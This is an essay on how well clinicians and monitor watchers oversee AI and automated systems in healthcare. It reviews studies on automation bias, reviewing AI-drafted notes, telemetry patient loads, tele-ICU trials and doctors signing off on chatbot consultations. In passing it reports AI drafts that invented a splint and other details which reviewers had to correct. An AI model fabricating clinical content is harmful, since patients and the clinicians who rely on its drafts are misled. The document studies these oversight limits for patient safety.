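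| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the last 40 in this experiment, so they weren't rare. The radiologists still deferred to them, so a reviewer can miss most errors even without the low-prevalence effect. If a correct grade counts as catching the error, the 30% detection rate in the earlier table is within the range that Dratsch and colleagues found. However, the radiologists had no real patients to protect, and they had reason to trust the product because they had just seen it give ten correct answers in a row.

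Some of the wrong grades may have come from radiologists who would have been wrong without the software. A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the software's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their cited sources and could revise their own.

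The AI system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (64.6%). Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to.

These groups are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician who was already wavering may have judged the source more generously, so the citation may not have changed their mind. Even so, showing sources may not protect against a wrong answer, because a real source that seems relevant may make the answer more convincing.

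It's less clear whether a higher workload makes automation bias worse. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says that people are especially likely to over-rely on automation when they are short of time or have a high workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence on time pressure inconclusive and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A clinic therefore can't assume that giving each reviewer fewer patients or sessions to supervise will restore their independent judgement.

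### How clinicians handle AI drafts

Tests of AI-drafted documents more closely resemble the work of signing off. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians (83%) removed it, and the least experienced left it in. With only one error and six physicians, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

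The audit also found six omissions. These may not have mattered much, because when the physicians wrote notes on the same cases without AI help, 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same items. Important omissions would be harder to catch than the invented splint. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, explains that a reader has to notice that something is missing rather than correct something on the page.

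The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those notes, and the low-prevalence effect should be weakest when errors are common. Checking also takes time. Clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

Clinicians who use AI to write up their own consultations differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Doctors can report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show what share of errors they caught. These doctors had just spoken to the patient. A doctor who supervises a consultation conducted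 by AI has no memory of the conversation to compare with the summary, and would probably catch fewer errors unless they read the transcript.

A clinician's edits to an AI draft aren't evidence that they caught an error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a doctor might cut two polite sentences and leave a wrong instruction in place.

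*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who hadn't, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic. It is weaker evidence about sign-off, because the specialists saw the patients themselves, and doctors who barely read the chatbot's output would have produced the same result.

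### Attempts to improve detection

In a *JAMA* commentary, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe, and they suggest designs that would help clinicians stay vigilant (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, 2024).

Toro-Tobon (2026) adds in *Clinician in the loop* that a doctor who notices an error may still have reasons to let it stand. In his example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Agreeing with the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation and a conversation to reassure the patient, and if the tool is right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis. The detection rate counts only errors that the clinician corrects, so the extra work and liability risk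 of overriding the tool lower it even among attentive doctors.

Showing reviewers more evidence has had mixed results in studies. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI system's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a link from "no known allergies" to the line in the transcript where the patient said so would make checking easy, but a doctor given a paragraph of plausible reasoning for a diagnosis would still have to work through the diagnosis to check it. In Lijo's model, easier checking also lowers the number of missed errors, even if the AI system doesn't improve.

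Another remedy is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. It also takes longer, because a doctor must read the whole transcript to reach an independent diagnosis. If that doubled the review from six minutes to 12, the ceiling in the earlier example would fall from 2,100 patients to 1,050.

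The evidence that training helps clinicians catch AI errors is weaker. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI may help doctors more if they have been trained to use it. But doctors can become more accurate overall by accepting more correct advice, without getting better at rejecting wrong advice. Long clinical experience is also a form of training, but the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

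Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing a delay before searchers answer, video recording them, and using eye tracking to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Experiments on having two people search have given conflicting results.

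Planting known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. In a separate block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. A T appeared in all of the added trials for about half of the students and in half of them for the rest. Both groups found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. Their false alarms didn't increase, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier experiment in which a similar method increased them. The benefit depended on how well the planted targets matched the real ones. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter planted more often.

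A clinic that planted errors in its doctors' reviews would need to use errors like the ones its AI system makes. Planting wrong doses might help a doctor catch wrong doses but not missed allergies. Planted cases also take up review time. If one review in six were a test, the proportion Becker and colleagues used, a doctor who does 42 reviews a day would check 35 real cases, and the maximum number of patients that doctor could supervise would fall from 2,100 to 1,750.

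Shorter shifts are the oldest remedy for declining vigilance. Mackworth's results led the air force to cut its radar operators' shifts sharply, and *The vigilance decrement* cites an experiment in which a break after 40 minutes improved response times. These results support regular breaks for clinicians who monitor live sessions. The case for limiting the hours of doctors who sign off on transcripts is weaker, because a rested reviewer still has few errors to find and still sees the AI system's answer first.

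Zhai's (2026) opinion piece, *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes letting AI prepare low-risk work and deliberately slowing clinicians down at high-risk steps. However, a forced delay by itself did not help in the search experiments.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a more radical response from Price, a legal scholar. For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight duties, along with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to work without constant oversight. Removing that oversight means setting d to zero in the formula. For the AI system with a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, removing the reviewer would raise missed errors from 7 to 10 and free 100 hours of a clinician's time for every 1,000 cases.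 Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the three extra errors are, since they could be anything from late refills to overdoses.

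## Watching many hospital beds at once

Hospitals employed people to respond to automatic alarms long before AI chatbots existed, and researchers have run a randomised trial of this work that varied the supervision ratio. In this form of live monitoring, a machine follows each patient's heartbeat, and a person decides whether an alarm is real and, if it is, gets someone to the bedside.

### From the alarm to the bedside

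In an intensive care unit, cables connect each patient to a bedside monitor. Patients on other wards usually wear a portable device that sends an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, to a bank of screens. Hospitals call this telemetry. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) describes several ways of staffing those screens. Some hospitals leave them to bedside nurses, who check the screens and listen for alarms between other tasks. Some smaller hospitals give the job to intensive care nurses who also have critically ill patients of their own. Others employ monitor watchers, nurses or technicians who don't care for patients directly.

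In *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals*, a 2016 national survey by Funk, Ruppel and colleagues, 61% of respondents worked at hospitals that used monitor watchers. Of those, 62% said the watchers sat away from the ward, mostly in a central room elsewhere in the hospital. Each watcher monitors between 16 and 72 patients at a time, according to Veeva's trial record *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

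When the software detects an abnormal rhythm, it sounds an alarm and the watcher checks the trace. If the problem looks real, the watcher phones the patient's nurse, explains what the data show and goes back to the other patients. Many alarms don't need a call, because they are false or concern something the staff already know about. *Hospital Technicians & Information Overload*, by Haight, Wetz and colleagues, puts the alarm load for cardiac monitoring technicians at 800,000 a month. That is about 18 a minute, day and night, so it must be the total for a whole team. People who hear so many unimportant alarms stop reacting to them. Sandau and Funk report that this problem, known as alarm fatigue, has led to preventable deaths.

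Delays can occur at every step. The watcher may be slow to notice the alarm or decide it is real, the call may not reach the nurse, and the nurse may be at the other end of the ward. *In hospital cardiac arrest* describes 18 simulations of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood until someone shocks it, on monitored wards. Staff took an average of 76 seconds to respond and 169 seconds to deliver a shock, so more than half the delay came after the first response. Times varied a lot, and a few very slow responses probably raised the averages.

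Experts recommend a shock within two minutes. According to Medical Xpress' *For hospital patients, defibrillation delays mean lower survival* (2008), 30% of patients in a study of this kind of cardiac arrest waited longer, and those who got the shock in time were much more likely to survive.

Sandau and Funk analyse a case in which a technician noticed the problem but the patient still died. The patient, a 78-year-old woman with dementia and a history of heart failure, was in hospital with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Technicians in another part of the hospital were monitoring her heart signal. One saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward several minutes before anyone there raised the alarm. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put the technician on hold, and while he waited he saw her heart slow further and then stop.

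He rang again and nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already treating her, or whether the trace was wrong. By then her nurse had come in for a routine check and found her without a pulse. She died after about 20 minutes of attempted resuscitation.

In a study that scored the technician only on detection, this case would have counted as a success. Giving him fewer patients probably wouldn't have saved her, because the fatal delay came from a busy nurse and an unanswered phone. Sandau and Funk recommend a protocol that says whom to call next when the nurse isn't available, such as a rapid response team. They also describe a model policy, written after a review of rules at 75 US veterans' hospitals, that requires bedside nurses to respond immediately to urgent calls from remote watchers. That rule can work only if the nurse is free to leave another patient.

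### The trial behind the figure of 40

In *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) assigned each of 42 remote telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours in a laboratory. The screens showed real recorded heart signals alongside one simulated patient. Participants also documented events and phoned to report them, as they would at work. When the simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, the researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

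Response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased. Participants with 48 patients missed the study's target of reporting the arrest in less than 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any of the smaller loads. Participants with more patients were also worse at recognizing less critical events.

Later papers turned this into a threshold. Sandau and Funk write that being responsible for more than 40 patients significantly delays the identification of serious arrhythmias. *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* draws the same conclusion, as does *Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue*, a 2017 editorial by Ruppel and Funk. All three cite the same trial and share a co-author, Marjorie Funk, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

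The trial supports the claim that 48 patients are too many for a 20-second target. It tested nothing between 40 and 48, so it can't show where in that range performance gets worse. It also doesn't show that 40 is safe, because response times rose with the load and watchers may already have been slowing down well before 40.

With only about eight people per load, the trial could easily have missed a difference between the lower loads. In a hypothetical case where one watcher in eight missed the target with 16 patients and four in eight missed it with 40, a standard statistical test would not find the difference significant. The trial found a clear problem only at 48 patients, but a hospital can't conclude from this that a limit of 40 is safe.

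The 20-second target covers only the watcher's part of the delay. In the mock emergencies, it took 169 seconds on average to deliver a shock, so a watcher who needed 40 seconds instead of 20 would add about 12% to that time. The extra delay could matter, because the average was already 49 seconds over the two-minute recommendation.

A newer experiment raises concern about loads below 40. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025) had 12 technicians watch 36 simulated patients for an hour. Only 52% of their responses were correct, and they were slightly better than chance at telling real events from other signals. Under the standard model for measuring this ability, someone with the technicians' level of ability who was shown one real event and one false one side by side would pick the real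 one about 63% of the time.

The technicians recognised urgent alerts in 9 seconds and the next two levels, which also came with a sound, in 35 and 39 seconds. Advisory alerts, which appeared silently on the screen, took 13 minutes. The software's ranking of an alert therefore affected the delay far more than any plausible change in the number of patients would.

Performance did not decline significantly during the hour, but the technicians' ratings of their own workload rose from 38 to 64 out of 100. We can't infer much about a real shift from one hour, because other experiments have found that vigilance falls over time. Ruppel and Funk note that monitor watchers often work 12 hours at a time, and that nobody had studied how alert they stay over a shift.

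### Where the watcher sits and who answers

In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (2022), Segall, Joines and colleagues later simulated arrhythmias in two wards at each of three working hospitals. They timed the monitor watchers in 62 simulations and the response on the wards in 128.

Wards with an on-site monitoring station responded faster than wards with a remote one. Response times increased when nurses felt busier, but participants' experience made no difference.

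Responses were faster when an intermediary passed the message from the watcher to the nurse than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. This is more surprising, because an extra step would be expected to add time. It may be because someone at a desk can answer the phone immediately and find a free nurse, while a nurse who is helping a patient can't. An intermediary might have saved the woman in the AHRQ case.

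Six wards are too few to isolate the cause, as Segall and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that uses intermediaries may also have better phones, more nurses or shorter corridors. Still, the results suggest that two hospitals with the same number of patients per watcher can get help to the bedside at quite different speeds. A maximum ratio taken from a hospital with good communication may be too high for one where calls go unanswered.

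### Hospitals with 26 and 48 patients per watcher

The best-known example of one technician monitoring many patients comes from the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital system. From March 2014 to April 2015, an off-site unit monitored patients on 61 wards at the main hospital and three regional ones, with up to 48 patients per technician. Lead technicians supervised the others. Sandau and Funk add that the unit had a telephone system with up-to-date nurse assignments, the nurses' direct mobile numbers and a separate crisis phone. These addressed several of the communication problems that can slow remote monitoring.

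According to Cardiovascular Business, 979 patients had a change in heart rhythm or rate in the hour before an emergency team was called to them. The unit gave accurate notice of 79% of these events, but not of the other 200 or so.

This is a rare example of a detection rate from a working hospital. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell what share technicians with 30 patients each would have detected. The rate also leaves out any serious arrhythmia that did not lead to an emergency call. Each technician could have at most 48 patients, so the average load may have been lower.

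Along with the new unit, the hospital introduced stricter criteria for putting patients on telemetry, and the number of monitored patients outside intensive care fell by an average of 15.5%. DeWaay and Steinberg point out that making both changes at once makes it hard to say which one produced the results. Cleveland Clinic's own article is titled *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, but a study without a randomised or crossover design can't establish that the unit saved lives, let alone that 48 patients per technician is safe.

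The unit sent 410,534 notifications to the wards, 48% of them about heart rhythm or measures such as blood pressure, according to Medical Xpress (2016). That is about 43 notifications an hour for the whole unit. With a dozen technicians on duty, each would have sent three or four an hour, so the calls probably took little of their time. This suggests that noticing events, rather than reporting them, limits how many patients a technician can watch, much as it limited the operators of simulated aircraft in the study by Cummings and Mitchell.

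Emergencies were much rarer. The 979 events amount to about two and a half a day. If a dozen technicians were always on duty, working 12-hour shifts, each would have met one about every ten shifts. In the laboratory trial, every participant met a cardiac arrest within four hours. People tend to miss more when targets are rare, and the participants knew they were being tested, so technicians in a real hospital may do worse with the same number of patients.

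The risk per bed also varies. In *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, a study of 72,199 telemetry orders at the Cleveland Clinic, 3.7% of orders led to an emergency team call, compared with 1.3% for patients monitored after heart surgery. If both groups stay on telemetry for equally long, a watcher with 48 heart surgery patients can expect about a third as many emergencies as one with 48 typical patients. Only half of the calls were for heart problems, so a watcher who sees only heart signals might get no warning of many of the others.

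*Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?* summarises a study that Funk and colleagues published in 1997 on a 26-bed heart ward at a university hospital. For nine months, a nurse did nothing but watch the ward's monitors. For another nine months, with no dedicated watcher, each nurse kept track of their own patients' monitors. About 1,200 patients stayed on the ward in each period.

| Outcome | With a watcher | Without a watcher |
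|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,185 | 1,198 |
| Sustained ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | 73 | 99 |
| Slow rhythms that needed treatment | 101 | 60 |

Leslie Hoffman, a professor of nursing, suggests in a comment on the study that the watcher may have prevented some of the fast rhythms by spotting early warning signs. She found the rise in slow rhythms difficult to evaluate. The watcher may have noticed slow rhythms that busy nurses would have missed, so that more patients were treated and counted. If so, the higher number would be a sign of better monitoring. We can't tell from the data whether this happened, because the study counted only the events that staff recorded.

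The researchers found no significant difference in deaths, but over the full 18 months there were only ten deaths, seven cases in which the heart stopped and six of ventricular fibrillation. To have a good chance of showing that a watcher halves the rate of ventricular fibrillation, a study would need about 19,000 patients in each group. This ward would have needed about 24 years to treat that many, 12 with a watcher and 12 without. Even a clear result would have shown only whether one watcher for 26 beds is better than none, not whether the same watcher could manage 40.

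### Remote intensive care and video sitters

Remote intensive care, or tele-ICU, lets specialists supervise critically ill patients at other hospitals. In some programmes, staff watch patients continuously and can order treatment. In others, a specialist joins the local team by video at set times and gives advice. Both cover more beds than a doctor at one bedside could, but the number of patients per clinician in a programme of scheduled rounds can't be used as a limit for continuous monitoring.

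The largest randomised trial, TELESCOPE, tested scheduled rounds in 30 intensive care units in Brazil that had no routine daily rounds with a qualified intensive care specialist (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*). Half of the units received video rounds led by a remote specialist, monthly meetings about their performance, and treatment protocols. The other half continued as usual.

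The remote specialists did not shorten patients' stays, which averaged 8.1 days in the units with video rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, stays were an estimated 8.2% longer with video rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a 5.4% reduction to a 23.8% increase. Hospital mortality was also similar, at 41.6% with video rounds and 40.2% without, according to Critical Care Reviews.

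The trial delivered only part of the planned supervision. Rounds took place only from Monday to Friday, and specialists saw patients on 68% of the days when a visit was due. They made about five recommendations per visit, and the local teams accepted 74% of them. Most patients entered the trial after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. Adriano Pereira, one of the lead researchers, suggested in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) that some units may have lacked the staff or resources to benefit from the advice. Similarly, the remote watcher in the AHRQ case recognised the problem but depended on people at the bedside to act.

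How much authority a remote specialist has may also affect outcomes. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues that attributes lower mortality and shorter stays to tele-ICU programmes when the remote staff can make decisions. But many of the studies behind such reviews were not randomised, and hospitals that give remote doctors more authority may differ in other ways. TELESCOPE provides much better evidence about advisory rounds, but little about continuous monitoring by staff who can order treatment.

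More frequent review may also help. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (Midega, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective study of Brazilian patients with COVID-19, found lower mortality and shorter stays among those who had more frequent remote rounds. If the rounds caused the difference, a specialist who took on more patients without working more hours would lose some of the benefit, because each patient would get fewer rounds. The study can't establish that the rounds were the cause, since units that held frequent rounds may also have had more staff.

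A second trial, TELESCOPE 2, adds remote nurses, physical therapists and pharmacists, and a programme to improve quality and safety. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* describes a study of 25 Brazilian units from January 2024 to January 2026, in which all units receive the service but start at different times. Searches found no published results. The trial should show whether a larger remote team helps, but it doesn't vary the number of beds per specialist either.

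Video sitters watch camera feeds from several rooms, usually to stop confused patients from falling or pulling out tubes. Searches found no study that compared sitters watching different numbers of rooms, though one may exist. The figure of 40 from the heart monitoring trial would be a poor guide, because a sitter whose system has no automatic alarm must spot a patient climbing out of bed unaided. The technicians in the study by Sanghavi and colleagues took 13 minutes to recognise alerts that made no sound. A person getting out of bed is easier to notice than a message on a crowded screen, but the sitter may have only a few seconds to react.

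### Software that chooses which beds to watch

The Cleveland Clinic later used software to raise the number of patients each person monitors. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, the cardiologist Daniel Cantillon describes an algorithm that picks out the few patients who may need closer attention at a given time. A technician then checks the patient's chart, heart signal and vital signs, and decides whether to phone the ward. About a dozen people monitor more than 1,000 patients this way, or more than 80 each, compared with the earlier maximum of 48.

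Technicians used to watch up to 48 heart signals but can now concentrate on one high-risk patient at a time, according to a later update from the Cleveland Clinic. They now review selected patients instead of monitoring signals live, so it would be misleading to say that each technician watches 80 patients. The useful measure of their workload is now the number of flagged patients per hour.

The software could well improve safety, since a technician who studies one patient's chart has more information than one who scans 48 traces. But technicians may never look at a patient the algorithm wrongly ranks as low-risk. A fair test would count emergencies among patients the algorithm did not flag, but neither of the hospital's two accounts gives that number.

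To make up for the emergencies that the filter hides, technicians would have to detect a larger share of the rest. The algorithm for implanted heart monitors that Bisignani and colleagues tested would have discarded 2.6% of true arrhythmias. If a hospital filter hid the same share of emergencies, technicians who had detected 79% without it would need to detect just over 81% of the remaining ones to keep the overall rate at 79%. That seems achievable if the filter removes most of the false alarms. If it hid 10% of emergencies, they would need to detect 88% of the rest.

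The filter can also do harm by ranking an alert too low. In the study by Sanghavi and colleagues, the wait was 9 seconds for the highest rank and 13 minutes for the lowest. An emergency that the software ranked lowest would stay on the screen, and a hospital could truthfully say that the system had not suppressed it, but for some patients the result would be the same as if it had.

Cleveland's algorithm may not be AI in the current sense. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 study of AI alarm filtering or AI room monitoring that reported both the number of beds per watcher and the number of missed events. A hospital that buys such a system today would have to collect those figures itself. Measuring only the fall in alarms would not be enough, because a filter can reduce alarms by discarding ones that signal real events.

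Human watchers also filter alarms for the nurses, and studies have rarely counted what they miss. Ruppel and Funk discuss a study at a hospital where watchers intercepted many alarms before they reached the bedside. Only two of the seven patients who went into cardiac arrest during the study were on telemetry, and neither arrest was due to a lethal arrhythmia. The study therefore couldn't show whether the watchers would have passed on a lethal arrhythmia in time. Ruppel and Funk call for research on patient harm and on missed alarms that mattered.

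A more radical option is to let a machine treat the patient without waiting for the watcher or the nurse. *In hospital cardiac arrest* also used its mock emergencies to test a defibrillator that recognises ventricular fibrillation and delivers a shock by itself. It responded in about 8 seconds and delivered the shock in 38, while staff took 169. For that rhythm, the device removes most of the delay however many beds each watcher has. It would not have helped the woman in the AHRQ case, because a shock doesn't treat a heart that is slowing to a stop.

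## Signing off AI consultations and prescriptions in primary care

A primary care doctor who signs off on an AI consultation usually has more time than a monitor watcher, who may have only seconds to act on an alarm, but has much more to check: a conversation, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. In 2025, Google tested how well doctors do this with g-AMIE, a version of its AMIE chatbot that interviews patients and leaves the medical advice to a doctor.

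### From interview to signature

Vedadi and colleagues instructed g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed") to ask about symptoms and history but not to offer a diagnosis or recommend a test, treatment or other step for the individual patient. It first takes a full medical history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks more targeted questions to narrow the list. It then summarises the conversation, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

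A separate AI agent checks every reply for personal medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it if necessary. Without this check, a patient could read a diagnosis in the chat and act on it before the doctor signed off. A rater found no such advice in 54 of 60 test chats and no definite breach in the other six. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

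After the chat, a third agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). The agent also drafts a message explaining the diagnosis and plan to the patient.

The doctor reviews all of this on one screen, which the researchers designed with advice from 10 outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation. The doctor can't ask the patient just a quick question, and some doctors who used the screen wanted more flexible ways to contact patients.

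Keeping the transcript beside the note lets the doctor compare the two. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had little reason to question that rating.

### What the doctors' edits achieved

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios by text chat. Under UK guidance, physician assistants should be able to handle the conditions in only half of the scenarios on their own. Each actor played the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice, write a note and draft a message.

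Twenty experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had done the interview. Another 19 doctors rated the quality of the work before and after the review.

The reviewing doctors sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios (56 of 60). The rate was the same for messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for those from early-career doctors. However, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half of the scenarios, often to add a test or move the patient to more urgent care.

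But their edits rarely improved the diagnosis. The raters judged the diagnosis better after editing in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases, unchanged in 43 and worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career doctors' 60 cases and in 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Part of the difference may arise because g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, and a draft that already deserves the top rating can only stay the same or get worse. g-AMIE listed the correct condition first in 81.7% of the scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

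Doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses slightly worse on average, which could be an argument for less review, but they tended to improve its recommendations for follow-up. Reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, although this finding is qualitative and doesn't give a detection rate. Sixty scenarios are also too few to show how often a doctor would stop a rare but dangerous mistake.

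The raters considered the reviewing doctor's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, mostly because they thought the doctor had edited the message badly. Doctors often disagree about the best wording or plan, so some of these criticisms may be matters of taste. Even so, a clinic shouldn't assume that a case is correct just because a doctor has signed it.

The reviewers didn't know which drafts came from AI, so the study can't show how much doctors defer to a draft when they know it does. In a real clinic they would know, and the automation bias found in other experiments could make them edit less.

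### How many more cases a doctor could handle

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. Suppose that a consultation takes 20 minutes. A review would then take 12, and the doctor could handle five cases an hour instead of three. Whatever the length of the consultation, the gain is

1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

This saving is useful, but it is far too small for a doctor to handle ten times as many cases. That would require a 90% saving, cutting a 20-minute consultation to a two-minute review, which is long enough to read about 500 words. g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than those written by the human interviewers, and the doctor is also supposed to check the transcript. Even the six-minute reviews in the earlier example of the capacity formula would require a 70% saving.

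The gain of 1.7 doesn't include time for follow-up consultations. The reviewers declined to send the message in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases. If each of those patients then needed a full 20-minute consultation, the average would rise from 12 minutes to just over 13, and the gain would fall to 1.5.

The 40% figure is uncertain because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to review cases or to conduct full consultations. They also chose the new scenarios to include more difficult conditions. If harder cases take longer to review, a comparison using equally difficult cases might show a larger saving.

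Other differences could reduce the time saved compared with an ordinary appointment. Most doctors talk to patients rather than type to them, and a spoken consultation may well be quicker than a typed one. Many appointments also include a physical examination, which the doctor would still have to do.

Reviews might become faster with practice. The doctors had no training in this kind of oversight, and Vedadi and colleagues expect that training would improve the results. Shorter notes might also help, since the doctors spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from human interviewers, and many of their edits cut text. However, with a shorter note, the doctor has to find more of the information in the transcript.

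The researchers interviewed seven of the reviewers and found that reviewing and editing took significant effort. They suspect that g-AMIE's long notes made the work harder, and they call for better measurements of mental load. The 20 doctors shared 180 cases, or about nine each. At five cases an hour, that is less than two hours of work, so the study didn't measure how carefully a doctor would read the last case of a full day.

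### Rating every reply or watching every chat

A doctor who signs off at the end of a consultation can't correct a misleading reply while the patient is reading it. Doctors supervise Alan Health's chatbot, Mo, more closely. A general practitioner rates each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the chat. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and the company excludes high-risk conversations.

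This could easily take more of a doctor's time than a single review at the end. Vedadi and colleagues mention 100 earlier AMIE chats that averaged about 13 turns each. If Mo's chats were about as long, a doctor with three new chats an hour would have to rate 39 replies, or about one every 90 seconds, as well as review three transcripts and write three summaries.

The 15-minute limit lets the doctor rate several replies together, but it also gives a patient time to act on a bad one. The delay probably doesn't matter for a question about a mild rash, though it might be too long for advice to stop taking a medicine.

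Supervision was even closer in the 2026 AMIE clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues. Seven physicians watched the chats live and spoke to each patient afterwards to answer questions and correct any errors. Each patient then saw a different clinician at the urgent care appointment, so using AI increased clinician hours per patient.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but 100 chats are too few to rule out rare harm. If one chat in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such case in 100 chats. At that rate, if each of the clinic's roughly 40,000 patients used the chatbot once a year, about 40 of them would be seriously harmed each year.

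The study also left out some of the patients for whom a chatbot might be most dangerous. The clinic's staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, and each had only one main complaint. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and those whose main language wasn't English. Participants also needed a device larger than a phone. A service open to everyone could have a higher rate of harm even with the same software.

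The number of chats stopped is a poor measure of error. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses omitted the final diagnosis in about 10% of cases, but the supervisors had no reason to stop those chats, because a calm, sensible conversation can still produce a wrong list. The appointment that followed protected the patients. A service that wanted one doctor to supervise many more patients would probably drop some of those appointments, and the study offers no evidence about what would happen then.

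### The review phases in Utah

Renewing a prescription is a narrower job than diagnosing a new complaint, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's chatbot verifies the patient's identity and reads the prescription details from a photo of the label or pill bottle. It checks them against the records held by Surescripts, a US prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

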